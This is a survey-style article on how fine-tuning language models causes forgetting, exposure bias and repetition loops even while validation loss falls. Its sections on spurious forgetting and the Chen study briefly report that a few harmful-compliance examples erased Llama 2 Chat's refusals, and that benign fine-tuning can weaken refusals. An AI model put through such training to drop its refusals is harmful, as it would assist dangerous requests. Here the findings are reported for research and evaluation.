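In the same work, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on its own unedited answers to the Tulu 3 prompts. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the data contained nothing new and should have left the model unchanged.

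On average, such training has no effect. If p is the model's distribution over answers, the expected update is proportional to

Σ p(y) · ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A real batch is only a sample, however. Suppose the model begins its answers in one of two ways, each half the time. Ten sampled answers will split exactly five and five in only about a quarter of batches. In all the others, training nudges the model towards whichever opening happened to be more common. After that update the stored answers no longer match the model's own distribution, so the rest of the data comes from a slightly different model. Thinking Machines offers this drift as a possible explanation.

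Marek and colleagues have evidence consistent with this. In their Verilog experiment, they used text generated by the original model to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. Matching the original model's full set of probabilities at each token almost eliminated forgetting. Training on the sampled tokens themselves worked less well, even though the two methods have the same average effect. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra noise from sampling.

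The drift also shows the limits of another explanation of forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) defines forgetting as a rise in loss on text from the original model's own distribution. It hypothesizes that training tokens to which the original model assigns low probability cause most of the forgetting, because they require larger changes to the weights. This would explain why unfamiliar domains cause more forgetting, and why Thinking Machines got better results with chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself than from Qwen3-32B. But training on a model's own samples still did harm, even though they contain few tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

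### Which abilities suffer most

Before its release, a chat model goes through post-training, the stages that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason through problems and behave as an assistant. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found that abilities gained in post-training are the most fragile. They fine-tuned four chat models on 5,000 invented news articles about changes in the world and tested them on the new facts and on seven general benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

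| Test | Pretrained model | Chat model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the news articles | – | 15.5 | 40.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
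| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

Fine-tuning most reduced the scores for instruction following, mathematics and programming, which post-training had raised by more than 20 points each. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the drop after fine-tuning was 0.83 for this model, and 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for the other three.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a chat model back towards its pretrained state. Qwen3-8B's BBH results support this. Post-training had made the model worse at BBH, and fine-tuning on the news articles raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9, close to the pretrained model's 56.5. But the movement is at most a tendency, because the MMLU-Pro results don't fit it. Post-training had also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on that test, and fine-tuning lowered it further, from 34.7 to 26.9.

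The damage also depended on the learning rate and the training data. The table shows results at the learning rate that taught Qwen 2.5 7B the most about the news. With a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting, ordinary fine-tuning reached 36.3 on the news questions, 76.7 on IFEval and 45.2 on mathematics. Compared with that, the rate used in the table added 4.6 points on the news questions but lowered IFEval by about 11 points and mathematics by about 21. Similarly, the last part of the move in the one-weight example did most of the harm. Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score stayed at 85.3 after training on biomedical documents, whose content the models already knew more about. All these comparisons use test scores rather than validation loss.

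*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of chat answers with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before fine-tuning, 23.5% after SFT on instruction-following examples, and 11.6% after SFT on general-knowledge questions. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles it won none, although its accuracy on the puzzles had risen by 25.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% in the same puzzle experiment. The researchers tracked accuracy on the trained tasks rather than validation loss, but their results show that a model can improve at its new task while giving much worse chat answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, so Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting.

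### Better translations with less use of context

Forgetting can happen within what looks like a single task. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models, now several generations old, on up to 89,000 human translations. They evaluated the models with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. This is a stricter test than validation loss because it scores the models' own translations.

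COMET scores generally rose, but more specific abilities declined, including the use of context. The German pronoun "er" can mean "he" or "it", depending on whether an earlier sentence mentioned a man or a table. Falcon-40B handled such cases correctly 91% of the time before fine-tuning and 85% of the time after 18,000 examples, while its general translation quality was still improving.

Fine-tuning also weakened control over tone. Given five examples of informal German, LLaMA-7B used the informal form 98.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 86.2% after fine-tuning on 18,000 examples. Yet its COMET score for German-to-English translation kept rising up to 36,000 examples. Across all the models, accuracy on tone correlated only weakly with COMET (0.16).

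Some abilities improved. Translations of idioms became less literal or stayed about as good as before. Stap and colleagues attribute this to the models having been poor at idioms to begin with. The study doesn't track validation loss, but it shows that a broad quality score can miss forgetting, even when it is computed on generated text from the right domain, if the test sentences don't require the lost ability.

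### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Testing every old ability is impossible, so a measure that needs only the new data would be valuable. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed one in September 2025. It measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's answers on prompts from the new task τ:

forgetting depends on E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)], averaged over prompts x from τ,

where KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)).

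Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. If the original model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two answers and the fine-tuned model assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.19 nats. If both models assign the same probability to every answer, the divergence is zero.

Validation loss can fall only if the model's predictions on the new domain move away from the original model's. How far they move depends on the training answers. Most tasks have several acceptable answers, and training on one the model already favoured changes it less than training on one it would hardly ever have written.

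Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They made dozens of runs with different settings, some using SFT and others using reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. The researchers measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less than the SFT models and stayed closer to the original model.

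To test the relationship thoroughly, the researchers built a toy problem with images of handwritten digits. The network had to label each image with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing together, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across about 500 runs and saved checkpoints per method, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both SFT and RL, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fit was much worse for changes in the weights, with an R² of 0.58 or less. It was almost as good, at 0.93, for KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers, so the direction matters less than one would expect from the headline formula.

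Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy problem to test what causes forgetting. Ordinary SFT might train the network to label every even digit 0, which forces it to abandon the other correct labels. The researchers instead calculated labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's own predictions. These "oracle" labels in effect keep the network's relative probabilities for the correct digits and remove the wrong digits. SFT on them caused even less forgetting than RL, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL, at least in this small network.

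The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt old abilities, and that nobody has tested the relationship on the largest models.

### Where the prediction fails

In concurrent work, Chen and colleagues tested the relationship on two small chat models and three new tasks. They trained some models on the models' own correct answers, some on answers from a larger model, and some with GRPO, a form of RL. Each cell below gives the KL divergence from the original model, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

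| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
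| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six rows, the SFT run with the larger divergence forgot less than the other SFT run. Over all 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

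That figure makes the theory look a little worse than it should, because it pools tasks with very different scales. The arithmetic runs have divergences many times larger than those of the knowledge runs, but similar amounts of forgetting. The researchers also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. But the four reversed rows don't depend on pooling, and they are more relevant to someone choosing between two SFT runs.

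Work from 2026 adds further exceptions. Padmanabhan and colleagues correlated divergence on the training domain with forgetting in two chat models. All four correlations were positive for the news articles, between 0.22 and 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical documents. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examined a method that improves a model by trying random changes to its weights. Old abilities declined as divergence rose under that method, but the two showed no association under GRPO, which explicitly penalized divergence.

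Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that the proposed measure is computed on the wrong prompts. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, and a shift on the new task reflects it only if the tasks are similar. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model had fully learned its old task, the rise in its cross-entropy loss on that task equals the KL divergence between its old and new predictions, averaged over the old data.

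Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a score can fall:

fall in average score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2).

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token. The average is over prompts from the old task and the old model's replies to them. The guarantee holds but is very weak for long answers. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, guaranteeing a fall of no more than 0.1 requires a divergence of no more than 0.00004 nats per token. At 0.004 nats, the formula allows the score to fall from perfect to zero.

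Their experiments also suggest that RL is not immune to forgetting. Earlier comparisons often used tasks several years older than the model, so the model might have seen them in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five sets of image-and-text problems released in 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained models on them in sequence. Models trained with standard RL also forgot earlier tasks. Adding GRPO's usual penalty on divergence, which applies only to prompts from the current task, slowed learning and did not reduce the forgetting.

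## Whether the lost abilities are gone or only suppressed

Suppose the clinic's model could write working code before fine-tuning and now answers a request for code with advice to see a doctor. Training may have overwritten the weights that programming depends on, or those weights may still work and the model now treats every prompt as a patient's question. In both cases, its programming score can drop to zero while validation loss on medical answers falls, so neither measurement is enough to identify the cause.

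### Guessing the task from the prompt

A prompt rarely states outright what kind of text should follow, so the model has to infer it. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan built an account of forgetting on this in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). On their account, fine-tuning shifts the model's guess about the task and can leave its skill at each task alone. As a formula:

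p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, task),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Fine-tuning can change the first factor without touching the second.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A remark about the weather fits casual chat 100 times better than it fits a medical consultation. If the model starts with no preference between the two, the odds are 100 to 1 for chat. Fine-tuning only on consultations then multiplies the odds of a consultation by 1,000. For the same remark, the odds are now 10 to 1 for a consultation, and about 91% of the replies sound like a doctor. If the user rewords the remark so that it fits chat 10,000 times better than a consultation, the odds return to 10 to 1 for chat, and most replies are casual again.

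Kotha and colleagues found that rewording prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data brought back abilities that had seemed lost. Since rewording a prompt can't restore an ability the model no longer has, these abilities were only suppressed.

### A test for recovery

The two explanations predict different costs of getting an ability back:

| What restores the ability | What it suggests |
|---|---|
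| A different prompt, with no training | The ability is intact and the model isn't using it |
| A few training steps | Most of the ability is still in the weights |
| As much training as a model needs to learn it from nothing | The ability is gone |

"A few steps" means little without a comparison, because some abilities are quick to learn anyway. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, supplied one. They trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Next they trained the models on twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any. A classifier counted the stories with a twist. This is one of the fine-tuned models that started level with the control:

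| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model clearly started ahead, so fine-tuning had left much of the ability in place. The percentages are noisy, though. Another model went from 88% at 30 steps to 50% at 300 and 75% at 3,000.

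### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. In their main experiment, they pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned and when. The biographies included details such as birthday, university and employer, and the researchers taught the model to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new invented people.

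Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Over the same steps, test loss dropped sharply on the new questions and rose on the old ones.

To test whether the old facts were still stored in the model, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final one. The two halves had no facts in common, and one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the test answers, and they must have remained stored through fine-tuning.

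This is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but weaker evidence that it can be recovered with little data, since half of the old questions is a lot. The same paper includes an example that took much less data. Ten training examples designed to make Llama 2 7B Chat obey any request cut its safety score, the share of harmful requests it resisted, from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals, written by the original model, brought the score back to about 99%. But there was no control model that had never learned to refuse, and ten refusals repeated for ten epochs might teach almost any chat model to refuse such requests.

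### Suppression first, loss later

The same model's lost abilities can be only suppressed at one point in fine-tuning and gone at another. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100. Its loss on English fell further, while its loss on French rose.

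The researchers then retrained checkpoints from different points in the English-only run on the bilingual text. After 100 steps of English, French came back almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as it took a model that had only ever seen English, so the ability had been largely lost rather than suppressed. By the end of the run, after 100,000 steps, the model could barely use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed it.

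They explain the two speeds with experiments on an artificial grammar, where they deleted half of the rules from the fine-tuning data. At first, every batch pushes the weights away from the deleted rules, and these pushes add up. With a learning rate η, a weight moves about η·t in t steps. Once the model has stopped using the rules, what remains is mostly random variation between batches. Random pushes partly cancel, so the weight moves only about η·√t. To travel a distance d therefore takes

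d/η steps with a steady push and (d/η)² steps with random ones.

If d/η is 100, the model stops using the deleted rules after 100 steps, and its internal representations of them decay after 10,000. Halving the learning rate raises these figures to 200 and 40,000. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern, with the first time varying with 1/η and the second with 1/η². A lower learning rate should therefore leave a longer period in which the damage is easy to undo.

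The step counts won't carry over to other models, because this model was tiny and each step covered about 33,000 tokens. The two-stage pattern also appeared only in some cases when two small coding models from Alibaba were fine-tuned to use a single formatting style.

The grammar experiments also show how the recovery test can mislead. When Luo and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned model with text that used the deleted rules, it processed the text correctly but continued it with the permitted rules. So an ability can survive even when a prompt fails to bring it out. Longer fine-tuning also slowed relearning before the internal representations had decayed, because it made the deleted rules less and less probable and retraining had to reverse that first. Slow recovery is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is gone, though quick recovery is still good evidence that it survived.

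Some losses are permanent because the model has run out of capacity, as in the Spanish experiment by Marek and colleagues. Such a model can regain the old material only by giving up some of the new.

### Facts hidden behind a shared shift

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied why a model can fail to produce a fact it still stores. Before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a score. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, it gives Paris 8, Rome 6 and Boeing 3. Fine-tuning on new facts whose answers are all companies might add 6 to every company's score, whatever the question. Boeing would then have the highest score, 9. But Paris would still score higher than Rome, and subtracting the 6 would restore the right answer.

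The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned it on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already had, rather than validation loss. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly eroded. The recovery happened without any old data. Recall never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's name gives a hint about its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training did not undo it.

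In both cases, most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed the largest component of the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest component also lowered recall of the new facts, and it didn't reverse the slow erosion, which seems to be actual loss rather than suppression.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired fine-tuned models by almost the opposite method, keeping the largest components of each weight change and removing the many small ones. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. In the 30 cases where a benchmark score had dropped by at least 3 points, the repair recovered 81% of the drop on average. The repaired models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks.

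It is unclear which part of a weight change does the damage, and the answer may differ between single facts and broad skills. Neither repair cleanly tests whether the lost abilities survived fine-tuning, because both move the weights partway back to those of the original model, which had the abilities. Restoring every weight would bring back all of them without showing what the fine-tuned model had kept.

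### Greek reasoning and the missing answer line

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four larger and more recent open models, two from NVIDIA and one each from Alibaba and OpenAI, to write out their reasoning in Greek when the question is in Greek. They judged the results by accuracy and behaviour, not validation loss, and concluded that the models retained almost everything they appeared to forget.

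For example, all 12 fine-tuned versions they compared scored lower than the original on Greek commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again, requesting only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a lead of 1.7 points. A lead that small on 300 questions is not evidence of improvement, but changing the prompt was enough to remove the loss.

The results for reasoning language are more mixed. After training only on Greek reasoning, the Alibaba model failed to follow the instruction to reason in English on all 1,000 Greek questions, although the original model had always followed it. But the fine-tuned model could clearly still reason in English, since it did so 99.3% of the time when the questions were in English.

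Getting the models to follow the instruction again was harder. After the researchers retrained them on pairs that gave each problem and its reasoning in both languages, the Alibaba model followed the instruction on 44.8% of the Greek questions. With the same kind of training, OpenAI's model followed it on 62.5% and the two NVIDIA models on none. A new prompt can therefore restore one part of a behaviour even when another part is hard to restore by retraining.

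OpenAI's model, gpt-oss-20b, had the largest drop in general ability. After the first round of training, it left out the requested final answer line on 70% of the Greek reasoning questions. Adding 2% of examples that showed how to close an answer cut this to 26% and raised its scores on a separate set of general tests:

| Average score | Original | Fine-tuned | With format examples |
|---|---|---|---|
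| Nine Greek tests | 61.2 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| Five English tests | 75.7 | 68.0 | 76.7 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the recovered points to format. That explanation is uncertain because the model doesn't write answers on these tests. Its score depends only on which of the given options it assigns the highest probability to, so a missing answer line can't directly lower the score. The format examples clearly helped, but the scores don't show how.

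On the Greek tests, an average loss of 3.2 points remains, with larger changes in both directions on individual tests. On the Greek version of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the repaired model scored 45.4, down from 55.5. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, it gained 9.2 points. Scores on the English MMLU also fell in all four models, by 1.3 points for Alibaba's and by 5.0 to 9.4 for the others. The researchers didn't try to recover these points, so they could be lost or only suppressed. These results also come from single runs, and in the same study, changing only the random seed moved one model's score on the Greek reasoning questions by 7.7 points.

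### What the difference means for the output

Suppressed abilities make generated text worse just as lost ones do, so any accurate measure of quality should count both equally. If someone asks the clinic's model for a three-sentence answer and gets a full page, the model's underlying ability to write three sentences doesn't help them.

A suppressed ability is easier to restore than one that is gone. Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough to bring it back. If not, a short round of further training may work, as when Thinking Machines recovered part of its model's instruction following without going back to pretraining. If the ability is gone, developers have to train the model on the old data again, through replay or full relearning, or return to an earlier checkpoint.

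A small amount of retraining often restores lost abilities only partly, and the amount needed grows as fine-tuning continues. The bilingual model needed almost no retraining to recover its French at step 100, but close to a full course of French training by step 1,000. Its loss on English, the only loss that a validation set drawn from the fine-tuning data would have measured, did not reveal the change.

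## Errors that grow when the model reads its own text

Forgetting explains poor answers to prompts that the validation set doesn't cover. But the clinic's model can also go wrong on an ordinary medical question, partway through an answer that began well. By then it is continuing text it wrote itself, including any mistakes, whereas in training and validation it continued only text written by doctors.

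Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. The usual claim, which dates from about 2015, is that the mismatch makes generated text worse and that the damage builds up as the text gets longer.

### Small slips in a long answer

Suppose that at each token the model has a 0.2% chance of picking something that no real medical answer would contain at that point, such as the name of a drug that doesn't exist. Over a 500-token answer, the chance of at least one such error is 63% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). After the first error, the model is continuing text unlike what it was trained on.

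These slips barely change validation loss. Moving 0.2% of the probability from good tokens to bad ones raises the loss by −ln 0.998, or 0.002 nats per token. Halving the slip rate would cut the share of answers with a slip to 39% but lower the loss by only 0.001 nats per token.

The harm depends on what the model does after a slip. It may return to normal text at once, or it may never return, so that every later token is bad too:

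| Length of answer | Expected bad tokens if the model recovers at once | Expected bad tokens if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| 200 tokens | 0.4 | 35 |
| 500 tokens | 1.0 | 184 |

If the model never recovers from a slip, doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens nearly quadruples the damage. The example assumes sampling and a constant slip rate. Greedy decoding never picks a token with a probability of 0.2%, but it is prone to repetition.

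### The quadratic bound and a reply to it

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed the case without recovery in 2010. Their subject was imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Language modelling fits this description if the expert is the author of the training text and each token is an action. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations from the expert's own recordings. If each of H steps can cost one point, the expected cost is at most about

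ε · H²,

leaving out constant factors. The first mistake can come at any of the H steps, and it can spoil all the steps that remain, which is H/2 of them on average.

Growth with H² is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell built a three-state task in which it happens. It occurs only if a mistake can ruin everything after it and the score adds up over the steps. If the whole answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, the bound grows only in proportion to H.

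Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training with log-loss, the loss that language models use, can avoid even this growth. The log-loss summed over a text's tokens equals minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability. Minimising this sum therefore fits the model's distribution over whole texts, which free-running generation samples from.

The argument is easiest to follow when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the learner are in exactly the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, and the learner's own mistakes add no extra factor of H. With n recorded examples and a set Π of candidate models, the guarantee is

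fall in score ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the total score. The length H doesn't appear, but the result has conditions:

- One of the candidate models must reproduce the expert exactly.
- The range of the total score must not grow with length.
- The set of candidate models must not grow with length either. This is plausible for a language model, which uses the same weights at every token.

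Real text also varies, since two doctors can answer the same question differently. When the expert's answers vary, the guarantee improves only with √n, not n, where n is the number of training examples. If the score is also summed over the steps, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length.

### What a low loss guarantees

A related bound applies directly to validation loss. Let d be the gap, in nats per token, between the model's expected loss and the lowest loss that any model could reach on such text. For answers of H tokens, the gap over a whole answer is d · H, which is also the KL divergence between the real answers and the model's. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

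fall in average score ≤ √(d · H / 2)

for any score between 0 and 1, compared with the training text itself. It has the same form as the bound on forgetting by Luo, Wang and colleagues, but for prompts from the new domain.

So if the training text is good, a low enough loss guarantees good free-running text, but the loss must be very close to its lowest possible value. In the slip example, with a gap of 0.002 nats per token over 500 tokens, the bound allows quality to fall by 0.71, close to the 63% of answers that go wrong. As with the bound on forgetting, keeping the fall to 0.1 would take a gap of 0.00004 nats per token, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text that precisely. While the gap is larger than that, the loss can keep falling without any guarantee about the output.

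The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also weakens when no candidate model can reproduce the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed problems in which the model with the lowest log-loss generates worse text than another model in the same set. The squared distance between its texts and the real ones can exceed the other model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They also proved that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this growth in general.

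This is the closest that theory comes to the problem of text getting worse while loss falls. When a model can't match its target, training that keeps lowering the loss can move it away from a version that writes better. One example given is a small student model learning from a much stronger teacher. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, might be another, but that is an inference. The proofs concern worst cases and don't show how common the problem is.

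### Why fine-tuning could make it worse

Fine-tuning on clean medical answers improves the model's predictions after well-formed medical text, but gives it no practice at continuing an answer in which it has already invented a drug or repeated a sentence. The model may also lose any ability it had to recover from such mistakes. The validation loss would keep falling because the validation answers don't contain them.

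This account is only partly based on measurement. Marek and colleagues showed that loss on other kinds of text can rise while loss on the new domain falls, but it is an inference that the model's own flawed answers behave like those other kinds of text. Testing this would require tracking the loss on text that follows the model's own mistakes throughout a fine-tuning run.

Thinking Machines makes a similar argument about distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's answers. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, its writing becomes less and less like the text it trained on. The company compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves come in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. The argument supports training on the student's own output, but it doesn't measure how much these mistakes lower quality.

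One of the company's examples shows how an early mistake can make later ones look normal. A small Qwen model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. A larger Qwen model then scored every token of the answer. It heavily penalized tokens that began a wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text.

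### Smooth loss and erratic walking

The best measurements of a smooth loss alongside erratic behaviour come from a simulated walking figure. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy an expert controller, using 900 recorded walks of 1,000 steps each and holding out another 100.

The validation loss measured how far the network's next movement was from the expert's in situations taken from the expert's walks, which is equivalent to teacher forcing. The reward measured how well the figure walked when the network controlled every step, as in free-running generation.

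The validation loss declined smoothly while the reward fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive updates. In one stretch of training, the reward varied by more than 50% of its maximum and the loss by less than 1% of its range.

Block and colleagues trace the swings to noise in training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, here 32, so the weights fluctuate. These fluctuations barely change any single movement, but each movement sets the position from which the next one starts, so over 1,000 steps tiny differences can determine whether the figure falls over. When the researchers shifted the weights of one good checkpoint slightly in various directions, models that walked well had nearly the same weights as models that walked badly, while the loss changed almost linearly.

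The swings persisted when every update used newly recorded walks, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. Larger networks and standard methods against overfitting didn't stop them either. Larger batches and a faster decline in the learning rate reduced the swings, as one would expect if noise caused them, but also slowed training.

Averaging the weights worked best. After each update, the researchers also updated a second copy of the network:

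averaged weights ← (1 − γ) · averaged weights + γ · current weights.

With a small γ, much of the jitter cancels out. The table gives the mean reward over the middle half of training and the range over which it varied, on a scale where the expert scores 1:

| Network | Ordinary weights: mean / range | Averaged weights: mean / range |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 4-layer network | 0.95 / 0.19 | 1.00 / 0.03 |
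| 4-layer Transformer | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.10 |
| Simple network, only 100 walks | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.79 / 0.21 |

In each row, the final validation loss was the same to three decimal places with and without averaging, so it didn't show whether a run was steady or erratic.

The swings went both up and down, though. With the full data, both networks in the table walked about as well as the expert once the learning rate had fallen to zero. Two of the other simulated bodies showed much milder swings. The type of loss may also matter. On the same walking task, Foster and colleagues found that validation log-loss tracked the reward closely in one training run, while squared error tracked it less well.

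### Stories that diverge

Block and colleagues ran a similar test on language. They trained a 270-million-parameter Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. During three stretches of 100 updates, they saved the model after every update and had it continue 1,000 held-out stories from their openings, using greedy decoding.

The validation loss barely changed from one update to the next, but the stories changed a great deal. Around update 5,000, consecutive checkpoints produced different completions for 89.2% of the openings. This fell to 76.5% around update 10,000 and 53.0% around update 15,000. With averaged weights, the figures at those three points were 4.9%, 2.3% and 1.1%.

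In one story, a boy called Tim and his dog Spot find a big ball near a pit. Within about 20 updates, the ending changed from Tim and Spot learning to share, to a girl joining their game, to a friendly frog rescuing the ball, to the ball being lost in the pit.

These completions are all fluent, and the researchers didn't grade their quality. A completion also counts as different if a single word changes. So the experiment shows that small changes in the weights can send a long text in a new direction, but not that the text gets worse. Someone comparing one output from each of two checkpoints could easily mistake such a change for a decline. For fine-tuning, the researchers mention only limited, informal tests in which averaging still seemed to help.

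### Repetition loops

Repetition is the most visible error that a model's own text can cause. In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing that models often wrote generic, repetitive text when decoding favoured the most probable tokens. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence had already appeared in the context, the more likely the model was to write it again.

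The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a domain's stock sentences, such as the clinic's advice to see a doctor, so it could make the model more likely to get stuck on them, though this last step is an inference.

Newer models still loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

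In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little, while their reasoning versions looped heavily. This suggests that the further training introduced the loops, although reasoning models also write much longer responses, which give loops more chances to occur. The comparison uses finished models and doesn't track validation loss during training.

Pipis and colleagues used a puzzle to show how minimising the loss can itself produce a loop. The model has to walk from a start to a goal, and at one junction it faces five branches, only one of which is right. The training walks take the right branch with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but if the model hasn't learned which branch is right, it minimises its loss by giving 0.3 to returning and splitting the 0.7 evenly, 0.14 to each branch. Greedy decoding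 picks the most probable step, so it returns to the start every time.

Compare this with a model that gives 0.16 to going back and 0.168 to each branch:

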